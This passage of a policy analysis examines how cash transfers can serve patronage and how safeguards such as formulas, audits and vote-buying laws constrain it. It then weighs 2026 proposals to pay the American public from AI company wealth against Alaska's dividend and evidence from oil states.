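The Swiss project failed because voters in the surrounding canton rejected the site in 1995, after the village had accepted it. Hazle has a similar problem with its neighbours in Sugarloaf Township, who are fighting a power line that would probably supply the data centre. They would not get the $10,000, and one family could lose part of its land to a transmission tower.

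## Fixed rules, official discretion and safeguards against patronage

NorthPoint chose which households to offer money, how much to offer and when to pay. A politician with this much freedom over a transfer can use it to win elections, and governments have tried to take that freedom away with rules.

### How discretion turns into votes

The simplest way for an official to gain from a transfer is to choose who gets it. In Brazil, municipal staff record the incomes that families report when they register for Bolsa Família. *Do Reelection Incentives Improve Policy Implementation?* (Frey, 2021) uses data on seven million registered households to compare mayors who could stand for re-election with those who could not. Mayors who could stand again were four times more likely to enrol households that were too well off to qualify. These households were then more likely to support the mayor, because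 they feared a successor would remove them.

Officials can also choose when to spend. Brollo and Nannicini (2012) compared Brazilian towns where an ally of the president narrowly won the mayor's office with towns where an ally narrowly lost. In the years before elections, towns with allied mayors got about a third more discretionary money for infrastructure. The gap arose mainly because the federal government withheld money from towns that an opponent had narrowly won, which left those mayors with less to show voters.

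A politician who decides neither who gets a payment nor when it is sent may still be able to put their own name on it. In April 2020 the US government printed Donald Trump's name on millions of relief cheques, although Congress had authorised the money and set the amounts.

The threat of removal works differently, because it depends on fear rather than gratitude. Let *p* be the chance that a family keeps its payment if the incumbent wins, *q* the chance if the rival wins, and *V* the value of the payments until the next election. The sum the family has riding on the result is

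(*p* − *q*) × *V*

A payment of $1,000 a month for four years is worth $48,000. If a family thinks it has a 95% chance of keeping the money under the incumbent and a 60% chance under the rival, it has $16,800 at stake in the election. A law that made the payment hard to cancel might raise the chance under the rival to 90%, which would cut the stake to $2,400. The rival could do the same by making a credible promise to keep the payment.

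The family's own vote hardly changes this risk, so the family has much more to fear from an official who can single it out and cut off its payments.

### Testing whether a benefit is programmatic

*Brokers, Voters, and Clientelism* (Stokes, Dunning, Nazareno and Brusco, 2013) classifies a benefit as programmatic only if its rules are public and actually determine who gets it. If a benefit fails either test, the book classifies it as clientelism when people lose it for failing to support the politician, and otherwise as a looser kind of favouritism, such as pork-barrel spending.

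Bolsa Família easily passes the first test because its income limits are public. Frey's evidence suggests that it partly failed the second in towns where mayors were seeking re-election. The same scheme can therefore be programmatic in some places and a source of patronage in others.

An AI founder making a gift can usually rewrite the formula, so it also matters how much notice the founder must give of a change and whether anyone can stop it.

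### Water tanks and political favours

If patrons depend on people's insecurity, a benefit that nobody can take away should weaken those patrons. *Vulnerability and Clientelism* (Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues, 2022) tested this in the dry north-east of Brazil, where many poor families ask local politicians for water, medicine or medical treatment. In 2012, 21% of the people surveyed had asked a candidate for such a favour, and politicians granted about half of the requests.

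The researchers worked with a Brazilian non-profit that builds household cisterns, concrete tanks that collect rain from the roof and hold up to 16,000 litres. Each cost about $1,000. The study covered 1,308 households in 425 small neighbourhoods across 40 municipalities. A lottery picked 189 of the neighbourhoods, and the non-profit began building there in January 2012, nine months before the local elections. An international development agency paid, and local politicians had no say in who got a cistern.

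| Outcome | Effect of living in a chosen neighbourhood, in percentage points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Asked a politician for a private favour | −3.0 | −5.5 to −0.5 |
| The same, among people who talked to a politician at least monthly | −10.9 | −17.2 to −4.6 |
| The same, among everyone else | −1.2 | −3.7 to 1.3 |
| Voted for the mayor, where the mayor stood again | −10.1 | −21.5 to 1.3 |

About 18% of people in the other neighbourhoods asked for a favour in a given year, so the first effect is a fall of about a sixth. Requests for things other than water fell by almost as much. The change was concentrated among people in regular contact with a politician, who were the most likely to be trading support for help.

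The voting result comes from official counts. Brazilian officials assign each voter to a voting machine, and the researchers asked respondents which one they used. They then compared votes on 909 machines, each against others in the same polling place. For every ten people from chosen neighbourhoods assigned to a machine, the mayor received about one fewer vote there and challengers about one more.

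This is weaker evidence than the fall in requests. The range in the table just includes zero, although the fall in votes is statistically significant by a second method that the researchers consider more cautious. The estimate also looks large. By the end of 2012, 67.5% of households in the chosen neighbourhoods had a cistern, compared with 20.2% in the others, where some came from other builders. If only getting a cistern changed votes, each person who gained one would have been about 21 points less likely to vote for the mayor. Some people still waiting for a cistern may also have changed their vote, which would make the estimate more believable.

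Bobonis and colleagues checked several other explanations. Politicians visited the two groups equally often and offered them similar handouts. People in the chosen neighbourhoods did not think their mayor was less honest or competent. The project built only about 14 cisterns per municipality, and the municipalities averaged 49,000 residents, so mayors had little reason to change their campaigns because of it.

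Ma, Monpetit and Nordstrom reproduced the results in 2023 but argued that the pattern among people close to politicians depended on how the study defined that group. Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues reply in *Response to "A Comment on Vulnerability and Clientelism (2022)"* that the pattern also holds under a stricter definition. The dispute does not affect the overall fall in requests or in votes for mayors.

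A cistern resembles Uganda's one-off grant, which also seems to have made people freer to support the opposition. Catalinac and Muraoka also cite South Africa, where support for the governing party fell after places got better water, sewerage and refuse collection, and Japan, where it fell after places got airports or bullet trains. The researchers who studied these cases suggested that residents no longer had to stay loyal to get these things.

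### Bolsa Família's effect on mayors

Frey (2019), in *Cash transfers, clientelism, and political enfranchisement*, tested whether monthly cash had the same effect. He used a funding rule from another programme because extra Bolsa Família had not been assigned to towns by lottery. From August 2004, that programme gave 50% more money for family health teams to municipalities with fewer than 30,000 residents and a score below 0.70 on the Human Development Index, which measures income, health and education. These teams visited poor households and told them about Bolsa Família. Towns just inside the limits should therefore have had more recipients than similar towns just outside.

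Frey concluded that sitting mayors lost part of their electoral advantage where politicians could not interfere with the transfers. Elections became more competitive, better candidates stood, and parties that relied on clientelism lost support. Mayors also spent more on services for the poor, apparently because buying votes had become less effective.

The design is valid only if towns did not alter their figures to qualify for the health money, and *Manipulation Test for Multidimensional RDD* (2024) reports no sign that they did. The design also requires Bolsa Família coverage to differ between towns inside and outside the limits, because otherwise the programme cannot explain differences in their votes. Samiahulin (2026) casts doubt on that difference in *Global Testing in Multivariate Regression Discontinuity Designs*. He re-examined the design with data from 2008 and estimated that coverage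 was about four percentage points higher in towns inside the limits, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Of the eight political outcomes that Samiahulin tested, only spending on the poor changed clearly, rising in some kinds of town and falling in others. He writes that all but one of the outcomes remained significant, but in his figures only one did. Mayors' vote share was 2.2 points lower inside the limits, but this difference was also compatible with no effect. He used only one year of data and notes that a differently weighted test might detect more, so Frey may still be right.

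The cistern trial is therefore better evidence that security weakens patrons. But Phillips points out that people with a secure income may still need a mayor's help with health care, schooling or clean water. Politicians can shift their favours to whatever they still control.

### Safeguards and ways around them

A published eligibility formula lets a family, a journalist or a court check whether an official followed the rules. The formula works best when nobody can adjust the answers to get a particular result, as in Uruguay. Bolsa Família relied heavily on income reported by families. *The local political economy of conditional cash transfers in Brazil*, Frey's 2016 thesis, found that mayors seeking re-election were more likely to encourage families to under-report their income. A universal payment avoids most of this problem, since officials need to check only that a person exists and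 is a resident.

Under independent administration, the people who handle enrolment and payment don't answer to the politician who would benefit. Mexico did this with Progresa by having a federal agency bypass governors and mayors. However, excluding local politicians can also remove a reason for them to run a programme well. *Local Electoral Incentives and Decentralized Program Performance*, by De Janvry, Finan and Sadoulet, examines an earlier Brazilian transfer, run by municipalities, that paid poor families to keep their children in school. The transfer reduced dropout by 8 percentage points, and the effect was 36% larger where the mayor could stand for re-election. Mayors who ran it well were much more likely to win. A mayor seeking re-election may therefore serve eligible families better but also enrol some who do not qualify.

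Attaching conditions to a payment gives officials another chance to use it for political gain, even when the central government sends the money. Bolsa Família recipients can lose benefits if their children miss too much school, and schools report the attendance. *The Political Economy of Program Enforcement* (Brollo, Kaufmann and La Ferrara, 2017) found that the president's allies did worse in the 2008 local elections in areas where more families learned of a penalty just before the vote rather than just after. Enforcement was also weaker before elections in which a mayor from the president's coalition could run again. An unconditional payment removes this chance for manipulation because officials have no attendance records to falsify.

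Enrolment freezes stop governments adding recipients shortly before a vote, as Mexico's budget rules did for six months. Governments can get around a freeze by starting earlier. India's code of conduct bars governments from announcing new grants once officials have called an election, but Bihar's payments to women began on 26 September 2025, ten days before officials announced the election dates, and continued through the campaign. A freeze on enrolment also doesn't prevent larger payments to people already on the list.

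Non-partisan labelling is meant to make it harder for politicians to claim credit for a programme. Mexican social programmes must state on their materials that they are public, belong to no party and may not be used for political ends. De La O's 2015 book, *Crafting Policies to End Poverty in Latin America*, argues that such rules result from political conflict. Presidents who faced a strong opposition in the legislature had to accept tighter limits on their programmes, because their rivals did not want to fund a campaign tool. If that is right, safeguards are most likely where the government needs its opponents' votes to pass a programme.

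No trial has tested Mexico's label on its own. An effective label could explain the finding that Progresa won no votes, but so could the programme's several other safeguards. Better evidence comes from Bangladesh, where local leaders lost undeserved credit for latrines after researchers told people where the money had come from.

Appeals protect people from sudden or vindictive cuts to their payments. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing, where they can see and answer the case against them, before it ends their payments. An official who wanted to punish a disloyal family would have to invent a reason and defend it at the hearing. Researchers do not seem to have measured whether such hearings make people vote more freely. The ruling rests on a constitutional duty that binds governments, so a founder's private foundation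 could stop paying without a hearing unless it had promised one in a contract.

Audits make breaking the rules riskier. Frey's thesis found that the prospect of re-election encouraged much less enrolment fraud where mayors faced a higher risk of a federal audit. This is the most direct evidence that any of these safeguards limits manipulation of a cash transfer. Audits work only if the auditors are independent of the people they inspect, and an audit may come too late to affect the election in question.

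A secret ballot stops an official from checking individual votes, but voters can give up some of that protection by declaring their support publicly. In the cistern study, 48.5% of respondents had done so for a candidate in 2012, with a sticker or shirt, a flag or painted wall at home, or campaign material at a rally. Declaring support is risky because a politician who wins may refuse favours to people who backed the loser. A patron can therefore treat a declaration as some evidence of how a person will vote, without seeing the ballot. Declarations were more common where drought was worse, which suggests that people who expect to need help have more reason to show loyalty.

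### Brazil's safeguard fails in 2022

Brazilian law bars governments from handing out benefits in an election year, except in an emergency or under a programme already funded in the previous year's budget. President Jair Bolsonaro, who had replaced Bolsa Família with a programme called Auxílio Brasil, was behind in the polls in mid-2022. That July, Congress amended the constitution to declare a state of emergency over fuel prices. Only one senator opposed the amendment. It allowed the government to raise the minimum Auxílio Brasil payment from 400 to 600 reais a month from August to December, and the election was in October.

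The ban failed because the politicians it was meant to restrain could change the constitution if they had enough votes. Opposition parties had little reason to vote against more money for the poor just before an election. In August 2024, long after the election, the Supreme Court struck down the emergency measure, but families kept what they had received.

Bolsonaro lost anyway, by 1.8 percentage points, to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, whose first government had created Bolsa Família. Lula also promised to keep the 600 reais. A family that believed him had no financial reason to prefer Bolsonaro, since its *p* and *q* were about equal.

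In *Can politicians make changes of cash transfer policies and lose votes*, Menezes (2025) compared changes in payments and votes across municipalities between 2018 and 2022. Bolsonaro tended to lose more support where the number of recipients, or the money per resident, had grown more. The pattern remained after Menezes accounted for loans recipients could take out against their benefit and for highway police vehicle stops around the election.

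Menezes says that this does not measure the programme's effect. The government may have expanded it most in places where Bolsonaro had done well in 2018 and so had more votes to lose. Inflation and the pandemic may also have hurt him most in places that needed more help. Menezes also suggests that voters may have credited Lula's party with the benefit. The estimates show that the expansion did not prevent Bolsonaro's losses, but we cannot tell from them how he would have done without it.

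A rough calculation suggests that the payments could have won Bolsonaro many votes without winning him the election. The number of recipient families rose from about 14.5 million in late 2021 to 21 million by the election, which raised the share of households covered by around nine percentage points. In earlier elections, each added point of coverage was estimated to gain the governing party between 0.05 and 0.18 points of the vote. At those rates, the expansion would have gained Bolsonaro between 0.5 and 1.6 points, and without it he might have lost by a margin of as much as five points. This leaves out any votes he won by making each payment larger, or lost among people who saw the increase as a bribe.

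### What US law forbids

52 U.S.C. 10307(c), one of two federal laws that deal directly with paying voters, makes it a crime to pay, offer to pay or accept payment for voting or registering to vote. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. A company that offered $100 to everyone who voted would break this law even if it did not favour any candidate. The section applies only when at least one federal office is on the ballot.

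The other law, 18 U.S.C. 597, bans paying someone to vote, not to vote, or to vote for or against a candidate. It punishes voters who accept payment as well as people who offer it. The maximum prison sentence is one year, or two if the offence was wilful. State laws cover state and local elections, and some are broader.

The Justice Department's manual on election crimes counts anything with monetary value as payment, including lottery chances and food stamps. It does not count help that makes voting easier, such as a lift to the polling station. An AI company could therefore offer free driverless taxis to the polls, but not a free month of its chatbot to everyone who voted.

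### Elon Musk's payments to petition signers

Musk's political group, America PAC, tested these limits in October 2024. It asked voters in seven swing states to sign a petition supporting free speech and the right to bear arms, and paid people for signatures or referrals. The rate reached $100 in Pennsylvania. The group then promised to give $1 million to a signer each day until the election. Only registered voters in the seven states could take part.

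The election-law scholar Richard Hasen argued that Musk's giveaway was illegal because an unregistered person had to register to have a chance at the money. The timing supported his view, since the daily prizes began two days before Pennsylvania's registration deadline. Musk's defenders could say that he was paying for a signature, which is legal. The Justice Department warned the group that the prizes might break federal law but brought no charges before the election.

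Philadelphia's district attorney, Larry Krasner, sued under state lottery and consumer protection laws. Musk's side told the court that America PAC had picked the winners in advance as suitable spokespeople, rather than at random, and that the $1 million was their pay. On 4 November, the day before the election, Judge Angelo Foglietta refused to stop the giveaway. The case was about whether the giveaway was an illegal lottery, so the ruling did not decide whether it bought registrations or votes.

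The same defence created a different legal problem. An Arizona voter, Jacqueline McAferty, sued Musk and the group for fraud, saying she had signed and given her personal details because she believed she had a real chance of winning. In August 2025 a federal judge in Texas, Robert Pitman, refused to dismiss her case, but his ruling did not establish that Musk had defrauded anyone.

Musk repeated the tactic before an election to Wisconsin's Supreme Court in April 2025. America PAC offered registered voters $100 to sign a petition against "activist judges". Musk also posted that he would give $1 million each to two people to thank them for having voted. He soon deleted the post and said that the money would go to spokespeople for the petition. The state's attorney general, Josh Kaul, asked the courts to block the payments. Two lower courts refused, and on 30 March the state Supreme Court declined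 to take the case. Musk handed over the cheques that evening. The candidate he supported lost by about ten points.

The federal ban did not apply in Wisconsin because no federal office was on the ballot. State law also bans giving people things of value to get them to vote, but the judges who refused to intervene did not rule on whether Musk had broken it. In both states the payments went ahead before any court had decided the main question. A donor with enough money may be willing to risk a later penalty if no judge will act before election day.

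### Gifts that the law leaves alone

The vote-buying laws depend on what the giver wants in return. They leave a lot of room for gifts that ask for nothing.

| Offer before a federal election | Position under federal vote-buying law |
|---|---|
| $100 to anyone who registers or votes | Illegal |
| $100 to stay at home | Illegal |
| $100 to sign a petition, for registered voters only | Disputed, and the rulings on Musk did not settle it |
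| $1,000 to every resident, whether or not they vote | Generally allowed |
| $1,000 to every resident if a named candidate wins | Unclear, but prosecutors could treat it as an offer for votes |

An AI founder could therefore send $1,000 to every adult in a congressional district a week before an election, sign each message personally, and say nothing about voting. A prosecutor would need evidence of an offer, such as a message linking the money to a vote. The founder's public support for a candidate would make people suspicious but probably wouldn't be enough evidence on its own.

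Coordinating with the candidate would be riskier, because federal law may then treat the money as a campaign contribution. Companies cannot contribute to federal candidates, and individuals can give them only small amounts. Candidates who promise money from their own fortunes also lack the protection that the Supreme Court gave Carl Brown, whose promise concerned public funds.

The law is better at stopping threats against individuals. A separate part of 52 U.S.C. 10307 forbids anyone, including private citizens, to intimidate or coerce people over their votes, and economic pressure can count. In 1961 a federal appeals court used an earlier, similar law to stop landowners in Tennessee from evicting Black tenant farmers who had registered to vote. A founder who cut off payments to particular families because of how they voted might face a similar case.

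A founder who ended payments to an entire district after an unwelcome vote would be much harder to challenge. The founder could cite falling profits or a change of priorities. Residents would have no right to continued payments unless a contract or law required them.

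## Plans in 2026 to pay the public from AI wealth

A law could give people a lasting right to a share of AI wealth if later politicians could not easily cancel it. In 2026 a senator, the president and the heads of two AI companies all suggested ways of sharing AI wealth with the American public. Their ideas have not yet produced a national fund. In *Silicon Valley Socialism*, an October blog post critical of the plans, Cameron (2026) still described an AI wealth fund as an idea in circulation.

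### Half of the largest AI companies

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026. It would tax AI developers, data centre operators, and makers of AI chips and robots if they have more than $200 million a year in AI revenue. They would pay in newly issued shares until the Treasury held half of each company. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the government, leaving its existing owners with half. If it later issued more shares, it would owe the government an equal number.

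Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the shares would be worth $7 trillion and that a 5% annual payout could give every American more than $1,000. That payout would total $350 billion a year, or about $1,029 for each of 340 million people.

Finding the cash would be harder. The bill bars payouts that would force the fund to sell its shares, and Sanders says the money would come from dividends, according to *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* (Mollenkamp, 2026). Private investors would own the other half of each company, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion for the fund to receive $350 billion. All the companies in the S&P 500 together paid about $630 billion in dividends in 2024. Some chipmakers are very profitable, but OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, were making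 large losses in mid-2026, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If the companies paid dividends worth 1% of their value, the fund would collect $70 billion, or about $206 a person.

Congress would also have to approve the payout every year. The bill lets Congress spend it on cheques, health care, education, housing or the environment, and sets no minimum for the cheques. The $1,029 is therefore the most the formula would allow at mid-2026 share prices, and nobody would be entitled to it.

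The payout depends on the average of the fund's month-end values in the same year. The table shows how a fall in share prices would affect the payout, before administrative costs.

| Share prices | Fund's average value | 5% payout | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,029 |
| Halve midway through the year | $5.25 trillion | $263 billion | $772 |
| Halve before the year begins | $3.5 trillion | $175 billion | $515 |
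| Fall by 80% before the year begins | $1.4 trillion | $70 billion | $206 |

A fall of 80% is plausible. The Nasdaq index, made up largely of technology companies, lost 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. Averaging over five years would make payments fall more gradually. If prices halved, the next payment would be $926 instead of $515, and payments would keep falling for four more years unless prices recovered.

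Sanders's office says the companies would bear any losses and the federal government would not. The government would not have paid for the shares or need to top up the fund, but the public would own half of each company, so it would bear half of any fall in value, and households would get smaller payments.

The bill had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it, according to Fortune (2026), and Roll Call (2026) called it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, which improves the prospects for AI legislation in general, but President Donald Trump could still veto it. Unpassed bills lapse when a new Congress begins, so Sanders will have to reintroduce his.

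### Donated shares, children's accounts and higher taxes

In April, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. The fund's returns "could be distributed directly to citizens" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Companies would voluntarily donate shares to the fund. Altman had already offered the Trump administration equity in OpenAI in 2025. Semafor reports that he had in mind a cross between Alaska's oil fund and Trump Accounts, the administration's investment accounts for children.

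By July OpenAI was discussing a gift of 5% of the company. The stake would be worth $42.6 billion at the $852 billion valuation from OpenAI's March funding round, according to Tom's Hardware. That is $125 per American, and a 5% annual payout would give each person about $6. OpenAI wanted other AI developers to give similar stakes. Even if every company covered by Sanders's bill gave 5%, the payout would be about $103 a person. The talks were very preliminary, and a deal would probably need an act of Congress, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026).

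Trump was open about wanting to make AI more popular. He told reporters that if Americans shared in AI's success, "they're going to like it better". He told the Daily Signal that giving something back to the public would "make it very popular" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Reveals Controversial Plan to Make Americans ‘Very Rich’*). Deutscher (2026) reported in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* that the ideas under discussion in June included a dividend for households.

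Trump's officials disagreed about who should hold the shares. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, favoured a sovereign wealth fund, while the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, preferred to put the equity into Trump Accounts. By law these accounts can hold only funds that track the whole US stock market, according to the White House's *Landmark Dell Gift Supercharges Trump Accounts for America’s Kids* (2025). Unless Congress changed that rule, someone would presumably have to sell the AI shares first, and a child's savings would then depend little on how well AI companies did.

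Rich donors already give to the accounts. Michael and Susan Dell pledged $250 each for 25 million children, and in July 2026 Gwynne Shotwell, the president of SpaceX, gave shares in the company for two million children's accounts. Michael Dell called her gift "legendary generosity" in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). A charity can choose to pay a whole group of children, such as all those born in one year or living in one state, so a donor could pay every child in a swing state through an account named after a president.

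In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei called for progressive taxation, which could be general or target AI companies. He also said that Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Congress would decide how to spend the tax revenue, whereas the co-founders can choose who benefits from their pledge. Anthropic has supported capital accounts for everyone, with priority for people whose jobs AI threatens, and The Financial Express reports that the company was exploring a "digital dividend". None of this had become a bill with a fixed payment.

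### Who would control the money

The plans differ most in what a household could do if the money stopped.

| | Sanders's bill | OpenAI's public fund | Shares for Trump Accounts | Higher taxes, as Amodei proposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the asset? | The federal government | A public fund, in a form not yet decided | Each child | Founders and investors keep it |
| Who sets the payment? | Congress, up to 5% a year | Undecided | The donor, for each gift | Congress |
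| Who can stop it? | Congress, by not voting for it | Whoever controls the fund; companies can also stop donating | The donor can stop giving, but can't take back past gifts | Congress |
| Who is likely to get the credit? | Sanders and the politicians who pass it | The donating companies and the president | Trump and the donor | The government of the day |

The strongest safeguards against patronage in Sanders's bill concern the fund's administration. Seven commissioners would manage the fund. The president would have to choose them from lists supplied by the leaders of Congress and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. No more than four could belong to one party, and the commissioners would have to publish how they voted the fund's shares. But they would not control the payments to the public, and nothing in the bill's payout rules stops a majority in Congress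 from approving a large payment in an election year and none in the next.

Owning shares could also change what voters and officials want. With a $7 trillion fund, a safety rule that cut the companies' value by 10% would reduce the maximum payment by $103 a person. The government would lose money too. Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute, quoted by Leddy in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, argues that the government cannot regulate companies neutrally while owning part of them. Sanders's bill tries to deal with this by requiring the commissioners to promote public safety and workers' welfare, and by protecting the directors they appoint if those directors put these goals above profit.

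A small donated stake would create a similar conflict without giving the public much control. When the 5% offer became public, the White House was deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models. One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like an attempt to gain favour with the administration. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, likewise suggests that the companies may want insurance against regulation. If so, they need the president's approval more than anyone else's.

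### Polls on taking a share

In the polling firm Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 69% of American adults supported the central idea of Sanders's bill, which is to require AI companies to transfer 50% of their stock to a public sovereign wealth fund. Verasight questioned 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June and weighted the answers to match the population, with a margin of error of 2.8 points. Support was 64% when the question linked the idea to Sanders, as Tilo (2026) reported in *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*. According to Verasight, 48% of Republicans were in favour even when the question mentioned him.

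Sanders published his bill on the day the poll began, so few respondents can have heard the arguments against it. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* lists several, including property rights and the risk of discouraging investment. Many Americans also own AI shares through their pension savings, and those shares would lose value as the companies issued new ones to the government. Support might fall once opponents spent money publicizing these arguments.

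Of the same respondents, 43% said the regulations AI companies propose were designed to benefit the companies rather than protect the public. A Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters that month, *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*, found more concern about large technology companies than about government.

People who distrust a company may be the most eager to take half of it, so the 69% support for a compulsory transfer isn't evidence that people would be grateful for a donation. The bill makes gratitude less likely by stating that a few oligarchs "have essentially stolen" the creative work on which AI depends. Someone who believes that will see the cheque as the return of their own property. Pollsters don't seem to have asked whether a payment would make people trust AI companies more or object less to what they do.

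### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid its residents from oil wealth since 1982. A 1976 amendment to the state constitution puts at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties and similar income into the Permanent Fund, which is now worth $91 billion, according to Fortune's *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (2026). Almost everyone who has lived in Alaska for a full calendar year, including children, can claim the same dividend.

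For more than three decades Alaska used a formula to set the dividend. The state took 21% of the fund's net income over the previous five years, set aside half of that for dividends and divided the money among the people who qualified. Then oil prices collapsed and left the state with a large deficit. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the dividend money, which reduced the dividend from around $2,050 to $1,022. A state senator and two former legislators sued, and in 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled for the governor. The constitution protects the fund's capital, but legislators have to approve each year's dividend like any other spending, regardless of the amount the formula produces.

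Since then the amount has depended on annual bargaining over how to split money between dividends and public services. It was $3,284 in 2022 (including a one-off energy payment), $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. A federal AI dividend that Congress had to approve each year would face the same bargaining from the start.

Alaskans have strongly defended the dividend. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83% opposed using some of the fund's earnings to help balance the state budget, even though the question said that dividends would be paid first. After Walker's cut, Mike Dunleavy ran for governor in 2018 on a promise to pay the full formula amount and repay what people had missed. Walker, who was far behind in the polls, withdrew less than three weeks before election day, and Dunleavy won. The cut probably hurt Walker, but his deputy had also resigned in a scandal a few days before he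 withdrew, and a Democratic candidate was taking some of his votes.

After campaigning on the dividend and winning, Dunleavy tried in 2019 to pay for larger dividends by cutting the state university and other services. Opponents quickly gathered tens of thousands of signatures for a vote to remove him, but the campaign never reached the ballot. He won re-election in November 2022 with just over half the vote, weeks after the $3,284 payment. One governor's career cannot show how many votes a payment wins, but it suggests that voters who regard a payment as theirs will punish whoever cuts it or cuts schools to fund it.

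There is little evidence that the dividend made Alaskans like oil companies more. In 2007 the legislature raised taxes on the companies' profits, and in 2008 it gave every resident an extra $1,200. Voters later sided with the industry. About 53% chose to keep a cut in oil taxes in 2014, and about 58% rejected an increase in 2020. But the companies heavily outspent their opponents in both campaigns, and many Alaskans depend on the industry for jobs, so the dividend may have had no effect on the results. Residents had no reason to see the dividend as a favour from Exxon or BP, because the cheques come from the state and carry no oil company's name, and the state owned the oil under its land before it sold any. AI companies, by contrast, are privately owned.

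### Would governments still need their citizens?

In the essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue, like 80,000 Hours, that the powerful would have less reason to look after people whose work and taxes they no longer needed. They compare this to the position of rulers with large oil revenues, who already have less reason to look after their citizens and many of whom neglect or repress them. A population that lived on payments from AI revenue would likewise depend on the goodwill of people who did not need its work or taxes.

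Oil states offer a historical parallel for testing part of the argument. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and other differences. He suggested that oil money lets governments tax people lightly, buy off opponents and pay for repression.

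Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that oil states might have been undemocratic even without oil. They followed countries over time, some from as early as 1800, and found that growing dependence on oil did not generally make a country less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the harm began only in the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies took most of the profits. Once governments had nationalised their oil, the profits went to rulers, and oil wealth made a transition to democracy less likely.

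If Andersen and Ross are right, public ownership of AI could have the opposite effect to the one Sanders wants, because it would give the government an income that does not depend on its citizens' work. At present the sum would be too small to have that effect. The US federal government collected about $5.2 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year, more than four-fifths of it from personal income and payroll taxes. The full $350 billion would add about 7%, whereas oil usually supplies most of the Kuwaiti government's revenue. The US would become much more like Kuwait if AI replaced most paid work, since taxes on wages would shrink as the fund grew. Leaving the shares in private hands would not remove the danger, because the wealth would then belong to people whom voters can't dismiss.

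Taxpayers seem to watch governments more closely than people who pay nothing. Laura Paler's *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013) describes an experiment in an Indonesian district that led some people to see local government as funded by their taxes and others to see it as funded by a windfall. The first group was more willing to monitor the budget and to take action against the incumbent. But clear information about how officials spent the money made people care about windfalls too, so a fund that published its accounts might keep more of this scrutiny than an oil ministry that kept them secret.

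### Gulf payments in 2011, and Norway

The Arab uprisings of 2011 tested oil states' use of payments to the public. In January Kuwait promised every citizen 1,000 dinars (about $3,500) and more than a year of free basic food, officially to celebrate national anniversaries. In November protesters stormed the parliament over alleged corruption. The prime minister resigned within two weeks, but the ruling family stayed in power.

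Bahrain's king promised each family 1,000 Bahraini dinars, about $2,650, on 11 February 2011. Mass protests began three days later. The government ended them by force in March, with help from Saudi troops and Emirati police. Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, wages, benefits and jobs, including 60,000 jobs in the interior ministry's security forces, and saw only limited protests outside its Eastern Province.

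The governments in these cases used both money and police, so we cannot separate the effects of the two. Bahrain's payment does show that last-minute cash may not calm people with deep grievances, in this case a Shia majority under a Sunni monarchy. If the payments helped elsewhere, they bought acquiescence from people who could not vote their rulers out, so we can learn little from them about approval and nothing about consent.

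Norway is the standard counterexample, which Drago and Laine discuss. It found large oil reserves in 1969, when it already had a stable democracy, independent courts and a tax system that reached almost everyone. It puts its oil revenue into a fund now worth around $2 trillion, invests the money abroad, and aims to spend no more than the expected return, about 3% a year. Parliament decides the spending in the ordinary budget. Norwegians get public services instead of cheques. The state still collects taxes worth about 40% of national income, so politicians need working taxpayers, although oil could have let them manage with far fewer.

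Like Norway, the United States would start with elections and courts. But Norway's example would be less reassuring if AI did most of the work, because there is no example of a country keeping its democracy after most of its people stopped being useful as workers. Alaska is closer in one respect, because it abolished its personal income tax in 1980 and relied on oil for most of its budget for decades. Its elections stayed competitive, but it belongs to a larger democracy, and its residents still work and pay federal taxes.

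### Pacification or bargaining power?

Some critics think a regular payment would keep people quiet while others kept the power. Douglas Rushkoff argued in *Universal Basic Income Is Silicon Valley's Latest Scam* (2018) that technology companies like basic income because it lets people go on buying their products without changing who owns anything. He wanted people to have assets instead. Musk's federal cheques fit his description well, since they would leave the ownership of AI companies unchanged.

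Supporters of basic income reply that people who can survive without a job or a patron are harder to coerce. The sociologist Erik Olin Wright compared basic income to a permanent strike fund, and the philosopher Karl Widerquist argues that it gives people the power to refuse bad work. The studies of Uganda's grants and Brazil's water tanks offer some support, because recipients of benefits that nobody could take back seemed more willing to oppose incumbents.

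Either effect requires a payment that is large and hard to cancel. Sanders's $1,029 a year is less than the typical American full-time worker earns in a week, so it would not support a strike, let many people refuse a job, or pacify someone who had lost a career. At $30,000 a year, both arguments would matter much more, and so would who could stop the payments.

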